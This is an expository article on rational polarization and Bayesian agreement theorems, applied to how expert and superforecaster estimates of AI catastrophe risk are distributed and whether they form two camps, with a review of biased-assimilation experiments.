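# Rational polarization and the expert split over AI catastrophe risk

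## Why Bayesians were expected to agree, and what polarization means

Rational polarization happens when people's opinions move further apart through reasoning that contains no mistake. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have studied it mostly with politics in mind, but it also bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Experts disagree about P(doom), the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Their estimates range from under one in a million to near certainty, even though they have read many of the same papers and watched the same systems appear. Observers often sort them into a concerned camp with high estimates and a sceptical camp with low ones.

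A gap this large makes it look as if either the sceptics or the concerned have misjudged the evidence they share. Between 1949 and 1976, several theorists gave this suspicion mathematical support by proving that, under certain assumptions, people who revise their beliefs correctly will end up agreeing. Many later models of rational disagreement keep the same rule for revising beliefs but drop one of those assumptions.

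### How a credence changes

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The credence a person holds before taking in a piece of evidence is their prior, and the one they hold afterwards is their posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, and a Bayesian is someone who follows it. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

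posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises credence in the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of a medical test for a condition that 1 percent of people have. The test comes back positive for 95 percent of people with the condition and 5 percent of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 99, or a credence of about 16 percent, so the patient is probably still healthy even though the result is strong evidence of the condition.

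Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim with probability p are log(p/(1−p)), and a piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, whatever probability the person started with. In base 10, the positive test moves the patient's log-odds from −2.00 to −0.72, a step of 1.28. The scale is useful for very small probabilities. Going from one in a million to one in a thousand takes about as much evidence as going from one in a thousand to one in two.

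Now suppose two doctors read the same results. One starts at 1 percent and the other, who gives more weight to family history, starts at 50 percent, but they agree on the test's error rates. After one positive result they are at 16 and 95 percent, further apart in percentage points than before. After three positive results with independent errors they are at 98.6 and 99.99 percent. Their odds differ by a factor of 99 at every stage, but that factor makes little difference to the probabilities once both are close to 100 percent. Because the doctors use the same likelihood ratio, they always move in the same direction.

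### The agreement theorems

The statistician Leonard Savage concluded in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth a nonzero probability will eventually learn it, provided the evidence is informative. Two people who see the same evidence should therefore end up agreeing, however different their priors.

Joseph Doob had already proved a very general theorem of this kind in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller 2018) sets out a version in which a person sees a long run of independent observations, all from one distribution that depends on the true state of the world. If different states always produce different distributions, so that the data can identify the truth, then the person's posterior concentrates around the true state as the observations accumulate. Two people whose posteriors both concentrate there come to agree. The guarantee covers only a set of states to which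 the person's own prior gives probability 1. The theorem therefore holds even for someone whose prior puts all its weight on a single answer, although that person could never learn that another answer is true. Miller regards this as a problem of badly chosen priors, but concedes that the theorem cannot settle whether learning will succeed at any particular state.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that opinions merge under certain conditions. In their theorem, two people with different priors watch the same endless stream of data, which eventually settles every question they have opinions about. If they agree beforehand on which events are possible, a condition called absolute continuity, then each is certain that their predictions will converge, so that even the largest difference between their probabilities for any single future event shrinks to zero.

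QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two agents forecasting tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. At first, one agent expects heads about 11 percent of the time and the other about 89 percent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart, but the distance between their forecasts across all future events has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23.

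Two limits matter for disputes like the one over AI. First, Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, object that absolute continuity already assumes a great deal of agreement, and that no rule of rationality requires it. They also point out that a person can be certain that opinions will merge even when merging isn't guaranteed. Second, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, observe that people can agree about future data without agreeing about the underlying state that produces them. Two experts could agree on how the next ten AI models will behave in tests but disagree about what that behaviour means for the risk of catastrophe.

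Robert Aumann's theorem concerns people who share a prior but hold different private information, the reverse of the situation in Blackwell and Dubins. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two such people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. In Aumann's example, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once in private, and one sees heads while the other sees tails. Their credences that the next toss will be heads are then 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, one announcement may not be enough, but repeated announcements will lead them to agree.

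Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to guarantee that two people agree. Aumann constructs a case in which they know that their probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3 and still differ, because one of them is unsure whether the other knows his probability. People can also agree without being well informed. In an example of Liang's, both people assign a probability of 1/2 and have nothing left to announce, although pooling their information would make them certain.

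These theorems leave open whether one piece of evidence could drive two Bayesians in opposite directions. In 2013 Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved that when a question has finitely many answers along a single scale, no public signal can shift the whole belief distribution of the person who starts lower down and that of the person who starts higher up. Danenberg writes in *Bayesian Polarization* (2026) that their proof reinforced the view that polarization and Bayesian learning are incompatible.

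The table lists four assumptions behind these results and what can happen when a model gives one of them up.

| Assumption | Where it is needed | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared priors | Aumann's theorem | People announce their credences, trust each other and still differ |
| Agreed likelihoods | Savage's argument; the two doctors | One finding raises one person's credence and lowers another's |
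| Evidence that identifies the truth | Doob's theorem | Endless data leave several answers standing, and priors decide among them |
| Common knowledge of rationality | Aumann's theorem | Each person puts the other's figure down to error |

Aumann had doubts about the first and last of these. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann remarked that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily, which might count against Harsanyi's view. But he added that each may also suspect the other of systematic bias. Acemoglu and colleagues showed that relaxing the assumption of agreed likelihoods even slightly can prevent agreement: a vanishingly small uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can leave two people's beliefs far apart after infinitely many signals, even while each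 is almost sure of learning the truth.

### Reflection

Bayesian updating also requires a person's current credence to equal the expected value of their future rational credence, a rule known as Reflection or the martingale property. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst writes it as P(q) = E(P̃(q)), where P is the person's current credence function and P̃ is the rational one after the update.

The medical test shows why the rule holds. Before the test, there is a 5.9 percent chance of a positive result, which would raise the credence to 16.1 percent, and a 94.1 percent chance of a negative result, which would lower it to about 0.05 percent. Weighting each posterior by its chance gives 0.95 + 0.05, or 1 percent, which is the prior. The patient can be 94 percent sure that the credence will fall. Reflection permits this because a small, likely fall balances a large, unlikely rise. It rules out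 an expected change on average, so someone who expects good evidence to leave them more worried on average should be more worried already.

The definition needs the word "rational" because a person who knows that ten drinks will leave them convinced they can drive safely has no reason to adopt that conviction now. Briggs notes in *Distorted Reflection* that the principle faces many apparent counterexamples, although philosophers have defended it by arguing that people who violate it can be led into a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Dorst argues that even rational updates can violate the principle when evidence is hard to interpret.

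Reflection applies to a person's own credences, not to their expectations about other people's. Liang presents a theorem of Kartik, Lee and Suen about two people who have different priors but agree on how to interpret new evidence. If higher readings always favour higher answers, and one person's prior leans consistently higher than the other's, each expects the evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to their own present one. So two camps can both welcome better evidence because each expects it to win over the other, though they cannot both be right.

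### Five patterns that go by one name

Discussions of polarization run together at least five things.

Persistent disagreement is a gap between two people's credences that shared evidence does not close. It can occur without either credence moving, as when two people at 20 and 80 percent read a report with a likelihood ratio of 1. Polarization occurs when two people's credences move further apart in opposite directions, often after the same evidence. The gap between the two doctors grew after the first test, but they did not polarize, because both credences rose. Nielsen and Stewart show that two people who are not already certain polarize on a claim exactly when the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 for the person with the lower credence and above 1 for the person with the higher credence.

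In their most striking example, two people give a claim G credences of 0.1 and 0.9, and they are about to see the toss of a fair coin that has nothing to do with G. Let A be the claim that either the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Before the toss, both people give A a credence of 1/2. Once they see the coin land heads, A is true exactly if G is, so their credences in A become 0.1 and 0.9. The toss has extended their disagreement about G to A, on which they had agreed.

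This is polarization, but not predictable polarization, which requires that people can foresee which way their own views will move. Tails would have sent the first person to 0.9 and the second to 0.1, so both know before the toss that they will end up 80 percentage points apart, but neither knows who will rise. Each person's expected posterior is still 1/2, so Reflection holds. Only an outsider who already knows how the coin will land can foresee the direction. Dorst's own polarization from an old friend, however, was predictable. He went to a university in a liberal city while the friend tended bar in a conservative town, and both could have guessed how their views on guns would drift. They were also going to meet different evidence, so predictable polarization does not require shared evidence.

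A group's answers are bimodal if their distribution has two separate peaks at a given moment. This can happen even if no one has ever changed their mind, as when a survey pools two professions with different starting views. Opinions can also move apart without forming a second peak, as when a narrow distribution widens.

Issue alignment means that a person's position on one question predicts their positions on others. Suppose four experts answer two questions, whether very powerful AI will arrive soon and whether it will be hard to control. At first, each expert holds a different one of the four possible pairs of answers. Later, two answer yes to both questions and two answer no to both. The group is still evenly split on each question, so it is no more divided on either, but an expert's answer to one now predicts their answer to the other. Danenberg therefore distinguishes alignment from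 divergence, then links them by proving that evidence that two issues go together can push two Bayesians apart on both.

The coin toss explains how two people can move further apart after learning the same thing, but it doesn't explain why a whole profession's opinions would form two peaks, or why experts' answers to one question would line up with their answers to the next. Linking that divergence to these group patterns needs a separate proof. A single survey on AI risk records where experts stand at one time, so it can show spread, peaks and alignment. But showing that experts have polarized requires the same people's credences at two or more dates.

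## How expert estimates of AI risk are distributed

The most recent large set of estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the organisers asked how likely AI was, under different assumptions about its progress, to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2 percent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10 percent if AI by then can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

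Expectations about the pace of progress therefore seem to explain only part of the disagreement. If one expert were certain of slow progress and another of rapid progress, and each gave the median answer for the pace they expected, their estimates would differ by a factor of five. Individual estimates in other surveys differ by factors of thousands or millions.

The institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for this question and no measure of spread. It gives both groups' medians for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put this at 70 percent and the median expert at 62 percent. The superforecasters' estimate was slightly higher here, even though superforecasters gave far lower estimates of extinction than AI experts did in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters seem sceptical of the most extreme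 outcomes, but not of AI doing serious harm.

People who work on catastrophic risk give higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range was 5 to 95 percent. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people said 70 percent or more. The figures are higher partly because people who think the risk is negligible seldom choose to work on it.

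### The earlier surveys

The AI Impacts surveys have a broader sample. In October 2023 this research group wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and 2,778 people replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that each respondent received one of three questions at random. The 1,321 people who estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. A second group estimated the chance of this happening within 100 years, and their median was also 5 percent. A third group estimated the chance that such an outcome would result from human inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. This higher figure is odd, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause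 the outcome, so the third group's scenario cannot be more probable than the first group's.

The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the answers, was 19 percentage points on the first question. Since the median was 5 percent, the middle half started somewhere between 0 and 5 percent and ended between 19 and 24 percent. At least three quarters of these researchers therefore answered 24 percent or less. The sample has a long tail of high estimates, but only a minority of the researchers could have been nearly certain of catastrophe.

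On another question, 68 percent of the researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so the researchers do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

AI Impacts also asked two of the three extinction questions in 2022. On the broader one, the median was 5 percent in both years, and the standard deviation rose from 22.1 to 23 points. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the two rounds, and the researchers' collective forecast of when machines could outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. If the field had been splitting over risk, the spread of answers should have grown noticeably. But the comparison is weak evidence about individuals, because only 149 people answered this question in 2022 and the two rounds did not track the same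 respondents.

Only 15 percent of the people contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think that worried researchers did not inflate the result. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it, and the median was still 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. When AlexChalk asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon, and the FAQ lists them as "coming soon".

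The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and debated them in teams. The table gives their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

| Extinction by | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
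|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 |

Whether the two groups disagree more about the near or distant future depends on how the gap is measured. From the 2030 forecasts to the 2100 forecasts, the difference grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points, while the ratio shrinks from 200 to 8. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the specialists as more pessimistic especially about long-run threats from AI, which is true in percentage points.

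The tournament's estimates also predate ChatGPT, and its forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI did reach that standard by then. Some participants may well have changed their estimates since.

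### One name for several outcomes

"P(doom)" and "catastrophe" refer to different events in different surveys. LEAP's threshold is the death of 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, researchers at MIT told a panel of 272 experts to count anything that caused more than one million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to reach this level within five years. Comparing that result directly with LEAP's 2 percent might suggest a large disagreement where there was hardly any.

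Even among the gravest outcomes, estimates depend on which one is being forecast. Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, but the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 2.13 percent. Estimates of disempowerment are even harder to interpret because people disagree about how bad it would be. One attendee at the 2026 summit thought extinction was less than 10 percent likely but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and said this might not be bad. In a small forum poll, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80 percent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The AI Impacts question combines extinction and disempowerment, so two researchers who both answer 5 percent may have different outcomes in mind.

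The format of a question can greatly change estimates of extinction risk. In one experiment connected with the tournament, the organisers gave members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts doubts that this effect changes its own median much, because a researcher who believes the risk is one in a million would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5. But by the same argument, answers of 0 and 1 percent may represent very different beliefs about the risk.

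Published estimates by well-known people have similar problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as 10 to 20 percent, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists it as about 50 percent. Differences in wording and format make it unsafe to combine figures from separate surveys, but they cannot explain most of the spread within the tournament, where participants all answered the same question in the same format and had months to discuss it.

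### Two camps or one broad peak

Some of the evidence cited for two camps of experts did not measure their probability estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, as finding two polarized camps, one with a low P(doom) and one with a high P(doom). Field's clusters came from correlations in how strongly 111 experts agreed with statements about AI. Such correlations are evidence of issue alignment, and they can appear even when risk estimates have a single peak.

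*Various AI doom pathways and how likely they are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more direct argument. It cites a poll in which the lowest and highest ranges of probability got the most answers. It argues that if people differed only over details, their answers should follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Two peaks would suggest that they use fundamentally different methods to estimate the risk.

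A commenter on the post replied that the poll did not show two peaks. Measured in log-odds, the middle ranges have finite widths, but the lowest and highest extend without limit. If opinion is very widely spread, those end ranges will collect many answers even when the distribution has a single peak. The commenter suggested that one normal curve would fit the poll, with a mean of −2.5 (a credence of about 8 percent) and a standard deviation of 5, both in natural log-odds. The table shows how this curve would divide people among five ranges.

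| Credence | Width of range in log-odds | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | unlimited | 34% |
| 1 to 10% | 2.4 | 19% |
| 10 to 50% | 2.2 | 17% |
| 50 to 90% | 2.2 | 13% |
| Over 90% | unlimited | 17% |

On a bar chart, these shares would fall from left to right, then rise at the end. Half the group would have estimates below 1 percent or above 90 percent, and an observer could easily name the two extreme groups after their most famous members. Yet the log-odds have one peak, and everyone in the example uses the same method.

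The curve is broad, but moving from one side to the other does not take extraordinary evidence. One standard deviation corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 148. A person one standard deviation below the mean has a credence of 0.06 percent, and a person one standard deviation above it has a credence of 92 percent. Moving from the lower credence to the higher one would take evidence as strong as between three and four independent positive results from the medical test described earlier, which had a likelihood ratio of 19.

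The same effect appears without any ranges at all. Let g be the density of people at each point on the log-odds scale, meaning the height of the curve there. The density at a probability p is then

f(p) = g(log(p/(1−p))) / (p(1−p))

The divisor p(1−p) is 0.25 when p is 50 percent but only about 0.01 when p is 1 percent. Converting log-odds to percentages therefore raises the curve about 25 times as much at 1 percent as at 50 percent, because it packs extreme estimates into a narrow range. A curve that is normal in log-odds and centred on 50 percent has two peaks on the percentage scale whenever its standard deviation exceeds √2 (about 1.4). The commenter's curve also has two peaks on that scale, very close to 0 and 100, with a low point at about 55 percent.

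A group's estimates can have one peak on one scale and two on another, so anyone who reports two peaks needs to say which scale they used. Log-odds are suited to studying why people disagree, because they track evidence. Percentages are often better for deciding what to do. Someone deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile may care very little whether the risk is one in a million or one in ten thousand, but a great deal whether it is 10 or 90 percent.

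The commenter's argument shows that one broad peak could have produced the poll results, but it doesn't establish that one did. The poll had only four ranges, so any three shares determine the fourth. A curve with an adjustable mean and standard deviation can come close to many such results, and a mixture of two separate groups might fit equally well.

The effect also requires opinion to be centred fairly close to 50 percent. In the tournament, excluding people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of estimates from superforecasters and experts combined ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. A normal curve with those limits would have a standard deviation of about 4, nearly as broad as the commenter's, but its centre would be below 0.1 percent. Only about 1 percent of people would then give estimates above 90 percent. A chart of their answers would show a cluster near zero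 and a thin tail of higher estimates, with no second cluster near 100 percent.

### What the tournament looks like on a logarithmic scale

The tournament's organisers published the individual answers, and a 2026 reanalysis took the base-10 logarithm of each estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. Two of the 29 AI experts gave answers far below the rest. On this logarithmic scale, the others were spread roughly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty, with no obvious gap dividing them into two camps.

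Half of the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent or less, so on an ordinary percentage chart their estimates sit close together near zero. On a logarithmic scale the estimates are widely spread, because the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding zeros, which have no logarithm. Superforecasters who all appear sceptical can therefore disagree with each other, in terms of evidence, more than some of them disagree with the concerned. For example, a superforecaster who gives one in a billion is further in log-odds from one who gives one in a thousand than the second is from someone who gives 90 percent.

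By contrast, the 2026 summit attendees look deeply divided in percentages, with answers from 5% to 95%, but in odds their highest answer was only 361 times their lowest. The answers from the tournament's 15 specialists in existential risk were similarly close, varying by one or two orders of magnitude.

Log-probabilities compress differences between high estimates more than log-odds do. In base 10, credences of 40 and 95 percent are only 0.4 apart in log-probability but 1.5 apart in log-odds, so a chart of log-probabilities would put a moderately worried group and a nearly certain one almost side by side. The lack of a visible gap among the AI experts is therefore better evidence about low and middle estimates than about high ones. With only 29 people, a small second peak could also go unnoticed.

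### How to test for a second peak

The dip test, which the statisticians John and Pamela Hartigan introduced in 1985, would improve on judging histograms by eye. It uses the cumulative distribution, which records what share of people gave each answer or a lower one. The analyst compares this with the closest single-peaked distribution, and the largest gap between the two is called the dip. The analyst then simulates samples from a distribution with no second peak to see how often chance alone would produce a dip that large. If this happens very rarely, the data probably have more than one peak.

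To fit a mixture model, the analyst assumes that the sample contains two hidden groups, each with its own mean and spread, and estimates these along with each group's share of the total. The analyst then checks whether two groups improve the fit over one by enough to justify the extra parameters. The model also gives each respondent a probability of belonging to each group, which researchers could use to see whether the supposed camps match professions or other beliefs.

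Two hidden groups can produce a single peak. The sum of two normal curves with the same size and standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A mixture model can also lead researchers to see two groups where there is only one, because two normal curves often fit a single lopsided group better than one does.

No one appears to have published either analysis for experts' credences in an AI catastrophe. Anyone doing so would first have to choose a scale, since the number of peaks depends on it. They would also have to decide how to handle answers of zero and people's habit of choosing round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent, which creates small artificial peaks. The 1,321 answers to the main AI Impacts question are the most promising data, though their many low whole numbers would make the bottom of the range hard to interpret. Until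 someone does this work, the evidence that estimates vary widely is much stronger than the evidence that they form two peaks.

### Peaks that come from recruitment

Even a clear second peak might reflect how researchers chose their participants. Pooling a survey of AI safety specialists with one of sceptical economists may produce two peaks, but their relative heights will depend on how many people each survey recruited. The peaks would reflect a real difference between the two groups, but they wouldn't show how opinion is distributed among experts as a whole.

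The tournament's groups are probably too close together to form two peaks. Their medians for extinction by 2100, 3 percent and 0.38 percent, are 2.1 apart in natural log-odds. At that distance, two equally large groups with normal distributions of equal width would form two peaks only if each had a standard deviation below about 1.05. Roughly two thirds of each group would then be within a factor of three of its own median odds, but the actual answers were far more scattered.

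Estimates are much more likely to form two peaks when people are selected for their views. For a 2023 project, researchers recruited 22 people who already disagreed strongly about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their estimates as 20 percent for the concerned side and 0.12 percent for the sceptics. These are 5.3 apart in log-odds, so two peaks would appear even if each side had a standard deviation of 2.6. The design suited a study of why people disagree, but it doesn't show that experts in general fall into two groups.

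Audiences can also be self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a Harvard University event gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before it began, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers in the AI Impacts survey, from which the question was adapted. Combining the two sets of answers would create a hump near 50 percent that mostly reflected who had chosen to attend.

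Lists of famous people's estimates have the same weakness, because people with striking estimates are more likely to be included. Sceptics are also less willing to name a figure. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and prominent sceptic, has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, but has declined to give an exact probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists eleven people, seven of whom gave estimates between 10 and 50 percent. It also lists LeCun at under 0.01 percent and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent, and those two are often quoted together to show how divided the experts are.

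## How background beliefs turn shared evidence in opposite directions

Surveys show how much experts disagree about AI risk, but not how they came to disagree. The experts may have read the same evidence and changed their views in opposite directions. Psychologists have often taken this as proof of bias, largely because of an experiment on capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, 1979). Several theorists have since shown that people who follow Bayes' rule can also diverge in this way, provided they disagree on another question that affects what the evidence means.

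### The capital punishment experiment

The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two studies the researchers had made up, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion.

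The students first saw a card with only the result of a study. They then read a fuller account, with the method, the data, objections from critics and the authors' replies. After each step they reported how far their attitude to capital punishment had shifted, on a scale from −8 to 8. The table gives the average shifts, where positive numbers mean a shift in favour of capital punishment.

| What the students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
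|---|---|---|
| Bare result: it deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Bare result: it doesn't deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Fuller account: it deters | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Fuller account: it doesn't deter | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both fuller accounts combined | +1.5 | −1.7 |

When the two groups saw just the results, both moved in the direction of the evidence. They diverged only after reading the details, when each group moved towards its own side regardless of which study it was reading.

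The students also rated how well the researchers had carried out each study. Supporters gave 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that didn't, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Lord and his colleagues called this biased assimilation, meaning that people judge evidence to be stronger when it fits their view.

### What later studies found

Guess and Coppock reproduced the result in 2014 when they gave the same materials to 118 people online (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*, 2020). Supporters again preferred the study that found deterrence, and opponents preferred the other. Supporters reported a shift of +2.6, and opponents reported a shift of −3.1.

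Guess and Coppock nevertheless reject the original conclusion, because everyone in the 1979 experiment read the same mixed evidence and there was no control group. In their own experiment, they randomly gave people different combinations of studies, such as two for deterrence, two against, or one of each. Reading a study either moved people's belief about deterrence toward that study's finding or left it unchanged. This was true of supporters and opponents, including those in the most extreme quarter at either end.

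A separate problem is that the students reported their own shifts, and someone asked how much their view has changed may simply restate the view. Other researchers have instead measured attitudes before and after the reading, and according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that did so has found polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial biased assimilation, but the polarization they observed on capital punishment was in self-reported changes. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence does move some people from a moderate position to an extreme one, but infrequently. Some of what looked like polarization came from people who had started out neutral and were forming a position for the first time.

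There is strong evidence that people rate studies by their conclusions, but only weak evidence that mixed findings drive whole groups apart. A rational account of polarization has to explain why people rate studies this way and how mixed findings could sometimes move two people further apart. It would fit the data poorly if it implied that this happens whenever people disagree.

### A second question behind the first

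*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives a simple case. Smith and Jones have left an unfinished chess game in a staff room. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has the white pieces, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones has them, so he concludes that Jones is better. Because their background beliefs about who has white differ, the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that Smith is better is above 1 for Alice and below 1 for Bob.

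Jern and his colleagues work out when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. They draw each situation as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each factor to whatever it influences. The two people agree on the arrows and on how strong each influence is, and differ only in their priors for the root factors, the ones that no arrow leads into. They must update in the same direction if every path from these factors to the evidence runs through the disputed claim, but they can update in opposite directions if some path bypasses it. For instance, a cholesterol test result might point to one disease in patients with low blood sugar and to another in patients with high blood sugar. The result could then make two doctors who disagree about the patient's blood sugar surer of opposite diagnoses.

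Jern and his colleagues show that the networks that allow people's beliefs to move apart are the same ones that allow them to move towards each other from opposite sides. Psychologists had usually thought that reasonable people might converge in this way but never diverge.

They then use such a network to reinterpret the capital punishment experiment. Suppose Alice is 80 percent confident that capital punishment deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the expert consensus agrees. Bob is 20 percent confident that it deters crime, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the consensus says it does. Both assume that if the consensus is right, 90 percent of studies will reach the correct answer. If the consensus is wrong, researchers are biased against the correct answer, and a study is equally likely to come out either way.

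One study for deterrence and one against, in a given order, then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the consensus is right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is wrong. Conflicting results therefore suggest that the consensus is wrong. For Alice, who thinks the consensus is against deterrence, this is good news for deterrence:

P(mixed results | deterrence) = 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218

P(mixed results | no deterrence) = 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122

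The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which raises her probability from 80 to 88 percent. By the same reasoning, Bob's falls from 20 to 12 percent.

The model also fits the students' reaction to the bare results. A single study moves Alice and Bob in the same direction, and each moves further when the study agrees with them. The model does worse with the fuller accounts, because it can't explain why supporters became more favourable after reading about a study that went against them. Jern and his colleagues acknowledge a mismatch of this kind in the group that read the opposing study second, but note that the 1979 paper gave no measure of variance, so the mismatch might be noise. Nobody asked the students what they thought the experts believed, and Jern and his colleagues claim only that the results do not rule out the possibility that the students reasoned like Alice and Bob.

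Two people can update in opposite directions without carefully tuned probabilities. Jern and his colleagues filled in the probabilities at random, 20,000 times for each version of the three kinds of network that allow opposite updates, and the two simulated people moved apart in 5 to 12 percent of trials. Even with a second variable, then, most pairs moved in the same direction or towards each other.

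### People with assigned background beliefs

To test whether real people respond this way, the same researchers gave 417 online participants an emotionally neutral medical puzzle. A patient had one of four diseases, which fell into two classes, and participants had to judge which class the patient's disease belonged to. A chart showed how common each disease was, and these rates made one class more likely. Participants then saw two test results that contradicted each other.

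In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease, which was in the favoured class, and the other pointed to a very rare disease in the other class. A Bayesian would attribute the rare result to error and become more certain of the favoured class. In a second condition, the tests pointed to the less common disease in the favoured class and the more common one in the other, which should make a Bayesian less certain of the favoured class. In a control condition, each test indicated only a class, so the results cancelled out.

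When the researchers prompted people to consider which test was accurate, 43 percent in the first condition became more certain, compared with 22 percent in the control. In the second condition, 63 percent became less certain, compared with 39 percent in the control. People's background beliefs clearly affected whether they became more or less certain. But many people's certainty changed in the wrong direction or not at all, and without the prompt, the most common response in the first condition was to become less certain.

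In *Diverging Opinions*, the economists Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) ran an experiment that also tested whether people could resolve their disagreement afterwards. Their model has two unknowns, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and people bet on whether the two match. Evidence about only one unknown doesn't help them predict a match. If Ann has private evidence that the first is 1 and Ben has private evidence that it is 0, both still think a match is 50 percent likely. If both then see public evidence that the second is 1, Ann will think a match is more likely than not, and Ben will think the opposite.

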